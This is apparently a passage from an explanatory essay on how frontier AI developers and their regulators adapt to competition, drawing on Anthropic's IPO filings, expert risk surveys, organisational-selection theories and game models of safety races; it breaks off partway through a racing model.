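# How AI developers and their regulators change under competitive pressure

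## What does it mean for AI companies and their regulators to adapt to competition?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Perhaps a dozen companies in the United States and China fit that description, and they compete hard for customers, money, chips and researchers. While competing, several have rewritten their safety policies, reorganised their ownership and changed their internal rules. The government bodies that oversee them have also changed in name and purpose.

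People often say that AI companies or their regulators "adapted to competition", but the phrase covers several different events. A company may have reconsidered a rule and dropped it, or copied a rival. An investor or a government may have forced it to change. Or perhaps no company changed anything, and the companies with one sort of rule outgrew the companies with another. The difference matters because a remedy that suits one case, such as persuading a chief executive, may do nothing in another.

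In each case, an institution changes. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and norms, such as a company's charter or an agency's mandate. Prices and product plans shift every month without any institution changing. A common institution in this field is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies when it finds them. Anthropic calls its own a responsible scaling policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company measures categories of risk as its models grow, and tightens its security and release rules when the models reach set thresholds.

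A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, gives the company's legal name as Anthropic, PBC, of Delaware. PitchBook (2026) describes the directors' duty as balancing mission and shareholder returns. The law largely lets directors decide how much weight to give each, so two PBCs can behave very differently.

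### The developers and the overseers

The main American developers are these:

- OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Amodei and other former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 because, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts, they feared OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely.
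- Google makes the Gemini models, and also supplies Anthropic with computing power and invests in it.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, trains its own models.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok.

China's AI developers are large technology groups (Alibaba, Tencent, and TikTok's parent ByteDance) and a few start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Most of them let anyone download their best models for free. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

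The overseers have much less in common with one another:

- The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models and publishes findings but cannot block a release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce, has tested models under agreements that developers enter voluntarily.
- The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
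- California, through a law known as SB 53, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.
- Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with access like an employee's inside a developer. They hold no public office, and they depend on the developer to let them in.

### What the race demands

Whether a developer stays at the frontier depends on its computing power, capital, speed and access to scarce staff. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made its accounts public, while OpenAI may not list until 2027 (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). The best figures are therefore Anthropic's, but they may not hold for a company like Google, which can fund AI from an older business.

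Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Less than a third went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. The company also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must commit the money before it knows what its next models will earn.

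Anthropic's share offering and the accompanying private placements totaled more than $107 billion, according to WGCU. The company had already raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Even so, Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. A developer in that position must keep finding investors who believe in its future.

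The scarcity of staff is harder to measure, since few companies publish what they pay researchers. Anthropic's revenue per employee over twelve months was $6.6 million, up from $1.4 million the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. This measures scarcity only indirectly, because the figure also rises when the company charges more or automates more. But it shows how much revenue depends on a few thousand people, any of whom a rival might hire. A safety policy that attracts researchers or drives them away therefore affects the company's business even if no customer reads it.

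The last demand is speed, as a training delay at Anthropic illustrates. On 30 November 2026, its CEO, Amodei, published an essay arguing for a slower pace (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he writes that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it acts as its developers intend). He calls the delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

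Amodei has an interest in this estimate because the closer the race, the more a six-week delay looks like a sacrifice. But independent estimates support the part about China. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a gap of six to seven months. Both figures are at the low end of his range.

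There is at least one commercial sign for the American half. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and partly blames a period when its models were weaker relative to those of OpenAI and others. If he is right, a few months of slightly weaker models were enough to affect revenue growth. He also mentions seasonal effects and customers' unease about data retention, so it is unclear how much model quality mattered.

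The American lead over China in AI is surprisingly small given the difference in computing power. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that even a tenfold advantage should give a lead of one to two years. ChinaTalk's explanation is that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and reuse methods that Americans have already proved, and that they would otherwise trail by 13 to 14 months. If so, the pace of American developers partly sets the pace of Chinese ones, and slowing down would shrink the American lead less than it first appears.

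Governments also compete, for national advantage, investment, and the presence of AI companies. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because "whoever wins AI wins". A regulator whose government holds that view will find it hard to impose a delay, whatever its legal powers. A larger lead might not relieve the pressure. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Qian also points out that evaluations have shown Chinese models behind throughout the past year, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up. If Qian is right, American regulators are responding to a perceived race, and better measurements of the actual gap may change little.

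### How dangerous experts think the race is

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk within their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

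One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race in ways that make them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its mean severity was 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the table. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments continued as they were (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6%). Their estimate fell to 7% when they assumed pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, one of the largest falls in the study.

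Saeri and colleagues warn that their design cannot show that racing is a fairly tractable problem, since a risk that starts high has more room to fall, and each expert may have imagined different countermeasures. The estimates may also be high because the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. About four in five panelists came from Europe or North America. If experts counted losses in market value, the threshold for catastrophe is far lower for financial losses than for deaths. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day in January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours.

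The experts on Saeri and colleagues' panel held developers and governments most responsible for managing AI risks. Saeri and colleagues infer that both may weaken at the same time, when each should make up for the other's failures, because the conditions that put cautious developers at a disadvantage also tempt developers to press governments for weaker rules. The panel did not measure whether this happens.

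### Four routes to the same result

Suppose that an industry's rules have come to suit the demands of competition. There are four ways they could have got there.

Selection is change in a population because some members grow and others shrink or disappear, without any member changing. Anthropic's rise changed the mix of institutions at the frontier in this way, because a new company with its own charter grew large beside OpenAI. The charter may or may not have helped it grow; The Paypers credits demand for its models, particularly its coding tool. Revision is change that an organisation makes deliberately while it carries on, as when Anthropic decided its next model needed a higher standard of security and alignment.

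Imitation means copying a rival, a profession's standard, or what a powerful outsider expects. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies brought out policies of their own within a few months of Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates cite a practice mainly to show that they fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much it attracts recruits. The timing of the policies is also weak evidence that rivals copied Anthropic, because the British government was asking developers for safety policies in the same months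 of 2023.

Imposition is change that an investor or a government compels. It can be hard to tell from imitation when a company guesses what a powerful outsider wants, so a sensible test is whether the outsider made a specific demand with a penalty attached. In 2026 the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. The demand failed, but a company with less money or fewer other customers might have given way.

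A pause commitment is a pledge to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not in place. Anthropic dropped such a pledge in February 2026. In a hypothetical industry, developers A, B and C have 40%, 30% and 30% of the revenue, and only A has made the pledge. Two years later the pledge covers almost none of the industry, and everyone attributes the decline to competition.

If selection caused the change, A kept its pledge, paused, shipped late and shrank to a 5% share as its customers moved to B and C. The evidence would be an unchanged policy document, a delay with a known date, and a loss of customers that followed the delay and has no better explanation.

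If A revised its policy, there is a dated new version with stated reasons, and perhaps a record of internal debate. The timing should fit events at A, such as a test result or a missed launch. A's share of revenue need not have changed.

The order of dates matters most in identifying imitation. If A imitated B and C, they would have been first to publish policies without a pledge, or with a competitor clause (a provision that lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones), and A's new text would resemble theirs. The strongest sign would be the same wording at companies in very different circumstances, including one with no commercial need for it.

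An imposed change should follow an outside demand, such as a condition in a funding agreement, a threat to a contract, or a new law. The company may object first, comply only on paper, or restore any pledge it dropped once the pressure lifts. The blogger thezvi says that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps its responsible scaling policy alongside it as the one it intends to follow. If so, this is roughly how a company responds when an outsider can make it write a document but not change its practice.

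Some of this can be put as arithmetic. Give each company a pledge value of 1 if it has the pledge and 0 if it does not, and the change in the share of the industry under a pledge splits exactly into two sums over the companies:

change = Σ (new share − old share) × old pledge value + Σ new share × (new pledge value − old pledge value)

The first sum measures the effect of selection, and the second measures the effect of policy changes, whatever the companies' reasons for making them. If A first shrinks from 40% to 25% and then deletes its pledge, the total fall is 40 points, 15 from selection and 25 from the deletion.

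The split doesn't account for foresight. A company that expects to lose customers by keeping a pledge can delete it before losing any, and the change will then count entirely as revision, although the threat of selection caused it. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it uses its own AI to speed up its research, so the company at least professes this kind of fear. But a prospectus is weak evidence of motive, because securities law pushes companies to disclose every danger they can think of. Stated reasons for a safety decision are also weak evidence. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post, for example, asked whether Anthropic's six-week delay was just the normal lull between training runs.

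Board minutes, the terms of funding agreements and private messages from officials would be better evidence than published policies and their dates, but outsiders rarely see them. Anyone who works only from the public record will therefore tend to find revision and imitation, and to miss imposition.

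## Which theories explain institutions by their success in competition?

A functional explanation claims that an institution exists, or persists, because it helps whoever has it to compete. This is a stronger claim than saying that the institution helps, since it could help and still exist for some other reason. One example is "AI companies have flexible safety policies because flexible policies let them keep up with rivals." But a policy can help a company only after the company has adopted it, so anyone who offers this explanation also has to explain how the benefit causes companies to adopt or keep the policy.

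Economists, sociologists and philosophers have offered several such theories, mostly between 1950 and 1990 and with ordinary firms or states in mind. Some don't require anyone to understand what is happening, while others rely mostly on people acting out of fear or ambition.

### Survival without foresight

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) starts from a problem with the standard economic assumption that managers choose the most profitable action. Under uncertainty, each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. One product may have a higher average profit than another but a wider spread of possible profits. A manager can prefer one of the two, but neither choice "maximises profit", since either could turn out better.

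Alchian therefore set motives aside and looked at results. Firms try different things, for good reasons or bad ones, and those that make losses eventually disappear. The remaining firms tend to have features that were profitable in the conditions of the time, even if no manager ever identified them. A firm can survive without performing well, as long as it does better than its actual rivals.

He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, though no traveller planned this. If the petrol supplies move to another road, some of the travellers stranded there can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes without anyone changing route.

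Interviews are a poor test of this process. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the industry's average use of labour per unit of capital falls. Similarly, competition could have changed the AI industry's safety rules even if every executive sincerely denied that it had changed their own company's.

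Firms can also survive for a long time through luck. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost his lead. Alchian reports that about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if the players left the game to their heirs. The usual approximation for the chance that a pair is still playing after n tosses, √(2/πn), gives nearer 80 and 8. In both calculations, the pairs that last do so only by luck. We therefore need to know how many firms started to judge whether a long-lived firm owes its survival to its practices. For this reason, Anthropic's rise is weak evidence that its charter or safety policy helped it, even before considering other causes.

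Alchian did not believe that managers are blind. He added imitation to the model because people who cannot calculate the best action will copy whoever seems to be succeeding. Many business conventions, such as a customary markup, are codified copies of someone's past success. Some copying mistakes turn out to be improvements. In his analogy with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. Because imitation is part of the selection process in Alchian's scheme, evidence that developers copied one another does not rule out selection.

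Alchian was more doubtful that a firm could find the best policy by trial and error. The firm would need to know whether each trial had succeeded, and it would have to be able to reach the best policy without ever doing worse along the way. A short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks may climb to the top of one rock and never reach the top of the mound. In a changing environment, the firm also cannot tell whether a trial succeeded, because it cannot compare the result with what another action would have brought. Then, he wrote, "Trial and error becomes survival or death". An AI company that relaxes a safety rule and then grows cannot tell whether the change helped, because its models, prices and rivals also changed in the same months.

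How common a practice becomes depends on how likely someone is to try it and how likely it is to survive once tried. Suppose 1% of companies try a strict rule and 90% of those survive, while 50% try a loose rule and half of those survive. Survivors with the loose rule will outnumber survivors with the strict rule by almost 28 to one, even though a company with the strict rule is much more likely to survive. The rarity of a safety commitment is therefore poor evidence that it makes companies less likely to survive.

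### What lasts from one year to the next

The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had neglected how successful behaviour is preserved and passed on. If a firm succeeds by accident, neither it nor its imitators know what to repeat. Selection also has little effect where competition is weak.

Winter and Richard Nelson filled this gap in their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They argued that firms run on routines, settled ways of doing things such as pricing, hiring or deciding that a product is ready to sell. A routine lasts because employees know their parts in it and because changing it is costly. When results are disappointing, a firm searches for something better, usually close to what it already does or among its rivals' practices. Meanwhile, profitable firms expand, so their routines account for more of the industry's activity. Bagg (2017), in *When will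 a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, describes how higher profits attract capital, which pays for expansion, new branches and spin-off companies. Other firms also copy the successful ones, and all of this can happen without anyone knowing what made the original routine efficient.

Testing a model before release is a routine in this sense. If developers with short tests grow faster than developers with long ones, most releases will eventually get short tests, even if no company has shortened its own. But Nelson and Winter also allow firms to change their routines deliberately, so their theory can fit almost any history. One of its more testable predictions is that firms search for new routines after disappointing results. A company that rewrites its safety rules while it prospers fits this prediction poorly, unless it judges its results against what it fears its rivals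 are about to do.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman put much less weight on deliberate change. In a 1977 paper they asked why there are so many kinds of organisation. The usual answer was that managers study their surroundings and adjust their organisations to suit. Hannan and Freeman agreed that managers try to do this, but thought that most organisations resist change.

Some of the resistance to change comes from inside an organisation. It has spent money on equipment and specialised staff that it cannot easily put to other uses, and its leaders see only part of what goes on. A reorganisation moves resources between departments, and those that lose out object at once, while the benefits are spread over everyone and come later. Old agreements about what the organisation is for also rule out some options. Few research universities, they noted, would respond to falling enrolment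 by giving up teaching. Other resistance comes from outside. Legal and tax barriers make it harder to enter or leave a market, information is hardest to get when conditions are unstable, and an organisation that abandons its accepted purpose loses legitimacy. A strategy that suits one organisation may also fail when all of them adopt it.

The stronger this inertia is, the more an industry must change through new organisations replacing old ones. The overview *Organizational Ecology* cites Hannan and Freeman's later formulation, from 1984, that organisations seldom succeed in making radical changes to their strategy and structure when their environment threatens them. Because of this inertia, the two researchers studied populations, meaning all the organisations of one form within a boundary such as a market or a country. A form is a blueprint for turning resources and information into action,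 and it can be seen in an organisation's formal structure, its actual activities or its norms.

They took their model of competition from ecology. Let X₁ and X₂ be the sizes of two populations that use the same resources:

dX₁/dt = r₁X₁(k₁ − X₁ − α₁₂X₂)/k₁

dX₂/dt = r₂X₂(k₂ − X₂ − α₂₁X₁)/k₂

Here r is how fast a population grows when it is small, and k is the largest size its environment could support if it were alone. The coefficient α₁₂ measures how much each member of the second population reduces the room for the first, compared with one more member of the first, and α₂₁ is its counterpart. Both populations can last in a stable balance only if

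α₂₁ < k₂/k₁ < 1/α₁₂

If the two forms depend on exactly the same resources, both coefficients equal 1, so no ratio of k₂ to k₁ satisfies the condition and one form eventually disappears. With coefficients of 0.9, the ratio must lie between 0.9 and about 1.1, so a slight disadvantage is enough to eliminate a form. With coefficients of 0.5, the ratio can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2.

Applied to AI, with cautious and incautious developers as the two forms, the model suggests that the outcome depends on how much the two overlap. If they sell to the same customers and recruit the same staff, even a small handicap will eventually remove the cautious developers. Cautious developers can survive a larger handicap if they have resources that the others use less well, such as researchers who prefer to work for them or customers who pay for reliability. Nobody has estimated these coefficients for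 AI developers, and doing so would be hard with about a dozen companies.

Hannan and Freeman pointed out some difficulties themselves. Unlike animals, companies can grow almost without limit, so a form may spread because one organisation expands rather than because many new ones appear. Counting companies would miss this, so shares of revenue or computing power are a better measure. A surviving organisation may also change from one form to another, which can look like selection. Hannan and Freeman proposed starting with cases where inertia makes such changes rare.

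AI developers may not be so slow to change, since several have rewritten their safety policies within a few years. Their research culture or their founders' control could be harder to change. By the late 1980s many organisational ecologists treated changes within surviving organisations as no less important than the founding and failure of organisations. Hannan and Freeman's 1977 paper had already allowed for this by treating the capacity to adapt as a trait that selection can favour. Adaptable organisations do worse than specialists in stable times and better in unsettled ones. If AI is unsettled enough, the companies that survive will be those that readily revise their rules, and selection will partly explain why they revise them often.

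### Why organisations come to look alike

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations are so similar, which is nearly the opposite of Hannan and Freeman's question. They argued that the pressure to organise in a standard, bureaucratic way now came mainly from the state and the professions rather than the market. Once organisations form a recognised field, with shared suppliers, customers and regulators, managers' attempts to improve their own organisations make them all more alike. They called this institutional isomorphism and distinguished three processes behind it.

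Coercive isomorphism comes from politics and the need for legitimacy. An organisation adopts the forms expected by those it depends on, such as a government that funds it. Some of these forms are imposed, and some are imitated. Mimetic isomorphism comes from uncertainty. When managers have vague goals or do not know which methods work, they copy organisations they believe are successful. Normative isomorphism comes from professions, whose members have similar training and carry the same standards from employer to employer.

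Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* reports that Powell noticed students going into the bathrooms in colourful clothes before job interviews and coming out in muted business attire. If every candidate wears muted clothes, an interviewer cannot tell from this whether such clothes make better employees. Similarly, the spread of safety frameworks among AI developers does not show that a framework helps a developer to compete. The frameworks could have spread through all three of DiMaggio and Powell's processes, since governments had asked for such documents, developers were very uncertain about how to manage dangerous capabilities, and their researchers move between the same few companies.

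Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, attribute the distance between the two schools to their different aims in using data. Ecologists want to test general models of how populations evolve, while institutionalists want to explain particular events in their time and place. An obvious test between them is whether organisations that refuse a standard practice do worse. If the refusers prosper, the practice probably spread for reasons other than its usefulness. If they fail, the practice may still be useless, because conforming can itself bring in money and official favour. For example, an AI company without a safety framework might lose government customers, and selection would then favour companies that have the document, whether or not they follow it.

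### When the competitors are societies

The same logic can apply to whole societies. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own momentum and shapes society. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's arguments, but in a 2015 article the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of the view with an explicit mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism.

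Some combinations of technologies and institutions make a society richer or stronger in war. A society without them may lose territory, wealth or independence, or it may adopt the stronger combination in time to avoid the loss. Either way, fewer combinations remain, so economic and military competition has narrowed the paths a society can take. Dafoe regards this account as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which pressures other than war and trade may decide which arrangements spread. Accounts that stress human choice and local culture can also fit within the broader theory.

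The range of lasting outcomes can be narrow over centuries and across many rival states, even though people may have wide freedom to decide how to use a technology over a few years or within one company. In Bagg's example, it was not inevitable that Columbus would reach the Americas first, or that Europeans rather than the Chinese would build colonial empires. But hierarchical states and advanced weapons helped societies wage war, so some society would eventually have used them, and they would have spread through conquest or defensive imitation.

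Dafoe's theory allows for both conquest, which is a form of selection, and defensive imitation, which is not. This makes the theory plausible over long periods but hard to test over short ones. Officials who say that whoever wins AI wins are making much the same argument about the present. Even if they are right, a safety law could survive intense rivalry if it puts a country at little disadvantage or makes its AI systems more dependable. Applying the theory to such a law would require knowing how much delay the law causes and how much delay a rival could exploit, and the theory includes neither figure.

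### The dispute over functional explanation

Karl Marx's work had led philosophers to argue over the general form of these explanations. He distinguished a society's productive forces, such as its tools, skills and technical knowledge, from its relations of production, roughly who owns and controls those forces. Marx seemed to hold both that the relations promote the growth of the forces and that the forces explain the relations, which many readers thought was circular.

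In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), G. A. Cohen argued that Marx's account of ownership rules is a functional explanation, and that it is coherent. A simpler functional explanation is that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them to fly. This appeals to a fact that held before the birds had hollow bones, namely that such bones would help a creature of that kind to fly, so later flight does not have to cause anything earlier. Likewise, on Marx's account, a society comes to have certain ownership rules because, given its level of technology, those rules would help its productive power to grow. When the rules begin to hold growth back, others replace them. Cohen called the generalisation behind such an explanation a consequence law: whenever a feature would have a certain effect, the feature comes about.

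Jon Elster accepted that this could be logically coherent but objected that it explained nothing without a mechanism. A feature may arise regularly where it would be useful only because some third factor produces both the feature and the conditions that make it useful. In biology, natural selection gives a general reason to expect useful features to persist. Elster argued that societies have no general equivalent, so anyone who explains an institution by its benefits must show how those benefits sustain it in that case. In a 1982 article, he required that the institution have an effect that benefits some group, that the group's members neither intend nor recognise the effect, and that the effect maintain the institution through a causal loop that includes the group. He thought very few explanations in social science met these conditions. One of the rare candidates was competition among firms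 that follow rules of thumb.

Cohen replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism behind it. For example, naturalists before Darwin were right to believe that animals have many of their features because those features are useful. He also listed possible mechanisms, including deliberate choice, chance variation followed by competitive selection, and learning through use.

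Evidence can show that a feature exists because it is useful before anyone knows the mechanism, but only where there are many cases to compare, including cases in which the feature would have been useful and did not appear. The naturalists had thousands of species, while a historian of economic systems has a handful of cases and a student of AI companies has perhaps a dozen companies over less than ten years. With so few cases, it is hard to rule out a common cause. If several developers drop their pause commitments just as those commitments become expensive, for example, a change of government might have both made the commitments politically unwelcome and intensified the competition that made them expensive.

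In 1990 Christopher Bertram proposed, on Cohen's behalf, that the mechanism is rivalry between states. A society whose ownership rules hold back production has less surplus to spend on soldiers and weapons. Stronger neighbours defeat it, dominate it or take it over, or its rulers reform it to prevent this. Rules that suit the growth of productive power therefore spread, even if nobody values productive power for its own sake.

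### Does rivalry between states close the gap?

There is some evidence for the pressure that Bertram relied on. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, studied twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. They measured adoption rather than invention because most countries get most of their technology from abroad. They started from the observation that adoption comes in waves. In some periods many countries take up many technologies quickly, and in others adoption is slow everywhere.

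Existing industries usually oppose a new technology, and governments often protect them with licences, monopolies or prohibitive safety standards. Milner and Solstad argue that leaders are readier to overrule this opposition when power is spread among more states, because a technologically backward country then has more to fear from attack or coercion. Consistent with this argument, they find that countries adopted technology faster when power in the international system was less concentrated. They call the effect "temporally causal", which means roughly that changes in concentration come first and help to predict changes in adoption. They also link government policies that promoted technology to worries about rising competition abroad.

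This supports Bertram's premise but somewhat weakens his conclusion. The study concerns the use of technology, while Cohen wanted to explain who owns and controls production. A government can buy foreign tractors without changing who owns the farms. Milner and Solstad also tried to explain worldwide waves of adoption, not why one country adopts faster than another, and a selection theory depends on differences between countries. There have also been few large shifts in the balance of power in two centuries, so the study has fewer independent tests than its roughly 90,000 observations suggest.

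A further problem is that competitive pressure can work through leaders' deliberate choices. Milner and Solstad quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and must catch up in ten or go under. He acted on the danger he saw, so the Soviet economy changed without a conquest. On Elster's strict test, if leaders recognise and intend a benefit, their reasons explain the change and no functional explanation is needed. So the better the evidence that rivalry works through frightened leaders, the less there is for selection to explain.

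The elimination of states seems a weak force by comparison. Conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945, and a government can survive for decades with a poor economy if it spends enough on its army or has a strong protector. Milner and Solstad's result implies that the pressure eases when power is concentrated. At such times governments can protect established industries at less risk, and institutions that hold back growth may last.

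Bertram's reply therefore answers the charge that no feedback mechanism exists, since rivalry between states is a real one and could in principle maintain institutions that suit growth. It does not show that this mechanism explains most of the institutions Cohen had in mind. Anyone who explains AI policy by rivalry with China should likewise specify whether the rivalry eliminates the losers or only worries the participants.

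### How much a Darwinian account adds

Bagg later made a quite different objection, that social scientists usually gain very little from knowing that a practice is an adaptation. He did not deny that Darwinian principles apply to society, and for the sake of argument he accepted the strongest version of the claim, that every social practice worth studying is an adaptation.

The assumption is useful to biologists because an animal must find food, escape predators and mate, so a puzzling trait probably serves one of a few purposes or persists by chance. Biologists can often run controlled experiments to find out which. A social practice, by contrast, may spread because it feeds people, wins wars, confers prestige, appeals to its audience or is already common, and these pressures can conflict. Experiments on the largest social questions are impossible or unethical. Social scientists also live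 among the practices they study, so they have usually thought of the likely explanations already and have difficulty choosing between them.

Bagg finds that a Darwinian approach adds only a little to the study of market competition, which ought to be its best case because profit is a well-understood pressure. If a machine makes widgets more cheaply, companies will buy it, and ordinary economics explains why. The evolutionary account helps with less visible matters, such as why one company's structure works better than another's, but its only guidance is to look for whatever makes efficient firms efficient, which researchers were already doing.

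The objection that competitive explanations can fit any outcome is a strong one for AI companies. If a developer drops a safety pledge and prospers, the success can be explained by saying that customers or investors saw the pledge as a burden, and if it keeps the pledge and prospers, by saying that the pledge attracted researchers or cautious corporate buyers. Researchers can make such explanations testable by naming the competitive pressure in advance and stating what evidence would count against it. It can also help to separate selection among companies from policy changes within them, as the Price equation does in general form, though this doesn't explain why either occurred.

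One of Bagg's arguments is weaker for AI companies. Social scientists may know the customs of their own society intimately, but outsiders know little about what happens inside these companies. A Darwinian account might therefore suggest a possibility that nobody has looked into, such as a change in the mix of companies that goes unnoticed while observers focus on policies.

Bagg does draw two lessons from the approach. The first is that "adaptive" does not mean beneficial. A practice can spread while harming most people, perhaps everyone, and its success shows only that it is good at spreading. The second is that if a harmful practice spreads because it gives an advantage, persuading one company or country to abandon it will not get rid of it, since somebody else will take it up. Bagg recommends changing the conditions that make the practice advantageous. For AI this might mean a legal duty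 on every developer, or liability for damage that makes careless releases expensive, though governments that compete for investment or serve the industry they regulate may be reluctant to impose either. If the companies are instead copying one another, persuading a single respected one might be enough, because the others would follow.

### The conditions that selection needs

Theories that rely on selection depend on similar conditions, whether their units are firms, forms of organisation or states. There must be enough units to distinguish a pattern from luck, as Borel's coin-tossers show. The units must differ for long enough to matter, and the unsuccessful ones must shrink or disappear. Successful practices must be carried forward, for example in the routines of a growing company or the habits of those who copy it. Conditions must also change slowly enough that a practice that worked last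 year works again, because otherwise each round of selection undoes the one before.

These conditions can hold to different degrees. They may also hold for one institution and not another at the same company, since a charter may stay fixed for a decade while a safety policy changes every few months. If they fail, imitation, imposition and revision are still possible explanations for an institution.

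| Condition | Evidence among AI companies | Evidence among regulators |
|---|---|---|
| **Many units** | A full count of everyone who tried to build frontier models, including those that failed or sold out. A link between rules and growth would have to hold across most of them, and not only for one or two famous companies. | A handful of national bodies is too few. Comparable AI laws in many countries or US states would allow a fairer test. |
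| **Lasting variation** | Companies keep different rules through several generations of models. If their policies converge within months, there is little for selection to act on. | Strict and lenient regimes exist side by side for years, without quick amendment or a federal law that overrides them. |
| **Exit** | Companies with costly rules lose revenue, computing power or staff after a dated event such as a delay, and some close or sell themselves to rivals. | Agencies seldom close. The nearest equivalents are abolition, a lasting loss of budget and staff, or developers moving their work elsewhere. |
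| **Inheritance** | Growing companies keep their rules as they expand, and former employees take those rules to new companies. Copying counts if the copyists choose successful models. | New laws reuse the text of older ones that kept or attracted developers, or new agencies take on their staff and methods. |
| **A slowly changing environment** | The same rule helps or hurts growth in the same way for several years, despite new models, new investors and changes of government. | The same degree of strictness attracts or repels developers in the same way under successive governments. |

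## What do models and experiments say about when competitors cut safety?

A dozen companies are too few to separate a pattern from luck, so researchers have also studied races as games. A game specifies the players, the choices open to each, and what each player receives for every combination of choices. Researchers often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Such a model shows what would happen in a race that fits its assumptions, but not whether real races fit them. Experiments can at least test whether people behave as the models predict.

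### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build an AI so powerful that only the first one matters. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

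A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the second-best by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without letting the other team pass. If the leader chooses s, the second team can pass only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its payoff is then about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses

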